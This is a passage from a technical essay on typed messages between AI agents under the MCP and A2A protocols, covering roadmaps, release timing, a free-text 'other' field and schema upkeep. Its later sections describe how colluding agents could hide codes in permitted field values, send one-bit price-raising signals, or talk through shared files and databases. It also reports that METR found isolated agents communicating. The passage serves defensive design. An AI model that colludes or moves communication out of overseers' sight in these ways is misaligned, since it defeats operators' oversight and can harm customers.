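The roadmap also raises the possibility of deprecating labels that mark content as meant for the user or the model, because most developers haven't adopted them. Losing them would do little harm to security, since the server writes them. None of the listed deliverables would require clients to validate results or output schemas to be closed.

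Proposals outside the roadmap wait longer for review and have to meet a higher standard than those that fit it. A rule on validating tool results could probably fit under the redesign. But the maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking, not a firm commitment, and the working group for the redesign was still forming in August.

New MCP releases will come out every March and September. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives March 30, 2027 as the date of the next one. Proposals must be final and merged two and a half months before that, around mid-January. Anything that isn't ready will wait for a later release instead of delaying the specification. A new proposal for strict typing would therefore probably wait until at least September 28, 2027.

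Removing an old feature takes longer. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports a minimum of 12 months between deprecation and removal. If the March release deprecated free text in results, the earliest removal would be in March 2028. Before this policy, an MCP design principle described removal from the specification as "nearly impossible". Supporting old versions indefinitely is a burden on developers, and some large ones called these versions "corrosive tech debt" at a maintainers' meeting in New York, according to Model Context Protocol.

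An MCP extension could test strict typing sooner. To become stable, an extension needs a conformance test and one client and one server that were built independently and work together. But according to Model Context Protocol, the makers of the official software kits don't have to support it. The roadmap includes work on what the kits should have to support.

A2A is relying more on extensions. The roadmap from A2A Protocol (2026), last updated in March, includes software support for more of them and lists validation as a longer-term aim. A new version of A2A could probably add optional schemas to skills without breaking existing agents, but mandatory schemas would break any agent that doesn't have them.

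### Requests that no schema covers

The main objection to strict types is that people use agents because agents can handle requests nobody planned for. As a compromise, the draft standard *Structured Data Schema Interaction Protocol for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhou and Peng, 2026) gives agents a schema for each kind of job, plus an optional free-text field called `other`. Receivers must accept that field, and senders should use it as little as possible.

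In the draft's flight-booking example, a user asks for a business-class flight from Beijing to Shanghai next Monday, with a window seat. The schema has fields for everything except the seat, so `other` contains "window seat". If a validator limited the typed fields to two three-letter airport codes, a date in the next year, four cabin classes and one to nine passengers, they would carry about 42 bits. But the draft puts these limits only in descriptions, and it sets no maximum length for `other`.

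The free-text field can also contradict the typed ones. In another example, a user wants bigger eyes in a photo, but the sample message sets `eye_enlargement` to false and puts the request in `other`. A program that read only the typed fields would not enlarge the eyes.

A host can keep an option for unforeseen requests without showing their text to the model that acts. It can send requests marked `other` to a person, or to a quarantined model that chooses from a longer list. This works well for purchases and bookings, where most requests are routine and mistakes cost money, but poorly for research or debugging, as the bug-fixing agent's losses under typed handoffs suggest. Those agents need free text, so their operators should restrict what the agents can do instead of restricting the text.

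### The work of maintaining schemas

Closed schemas take more work to maintain than open ones. Suppose the weather server adds a ninth condition, `dust`. A client with an open string field would accept it, but a client with the closed list would reject the whole reply. With the closed list, the server and client would both have to move to a new version before either could use `dust`.

The time spent reviewing updates depends on how many tools an operator uses. A company with 40 outside tools that each change twice a year would have 80 updates to review, or 40 hours of work a year at half an hour each. A bank could easily spare that time, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't want to. Shared vocabularies reduce the work, because one group can maintain a definition that many companies use.

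Software can find the gaps in a schema. Under Zhou and Peng's proposal, if many customers use `other` to ask for seats, the airline's agent can suggest a new field with the values `window`, `aisle` and `none`. That field would carry only 1.6 bits, but the agent that suggests it also writes its description, so a client that adopted every suggestion automatically would let the sender change the rules. A person should approve each change, or the client should accept only fields from a published vocabulary.

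### Codes hidden in permitted values

Two agents that share a code can communicate through any field with more than one possible value. Types limit how fast they can do this, but no schema can prevent it, since a message with only one possible value would be useless.

Comparing the values with an independent source can reduce the rate further. Suppose the host checks each weather reply against a second service and rejects it if the conditions differ or the numbers are clearly wrong. The server might still be able to choose between two neighboring temperatures and among three neighboring humidity values undetected. Those six combinations carry 2.6 bits per reply instead of 17.4. At one reply every ten minutes, the server could send about 16 bits an hour, or two ASCII characters.

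This works only for facts that someone else can measure. A supplier's stock level or asking price has no independent source, so the host has to rely on rounding, rate limits and short lists of values. Those measures are good at stopping an agent from sending a document or a detailed plan, but they can't stop a one-bit signal, such as an agreed sign to raise prices. Preventing that requires limits on what the receiving agent can do, or a review of its decisions.

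### Channels outside the protocol

If the official messages become too narrow, agents may communicate through other channels, such as a shared file, a database record or a public web page. An agent may do this just to finish its task, without intending to evade the rules. In August 2026, the AI evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

Typed messages need a sandbox that stops agents from communicating in other ways. The operator can block all network connections except those to the gateway, give each agent its own storage, and remove tools that can publish text. Shared systems are harder to close off because two agents may need the same customer database. A free-text notes column in that database can carry anything their typed messages can't, so it needs the same length limits and checks as the messages.

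Restricting the official channels is worthwhile even if agents could use others. If the operator has blocked outside connections, the firewall logs an attempt to reach an unapproved address as a violation, whereas the same text in an ordinary A2A message would look like normal traffic.
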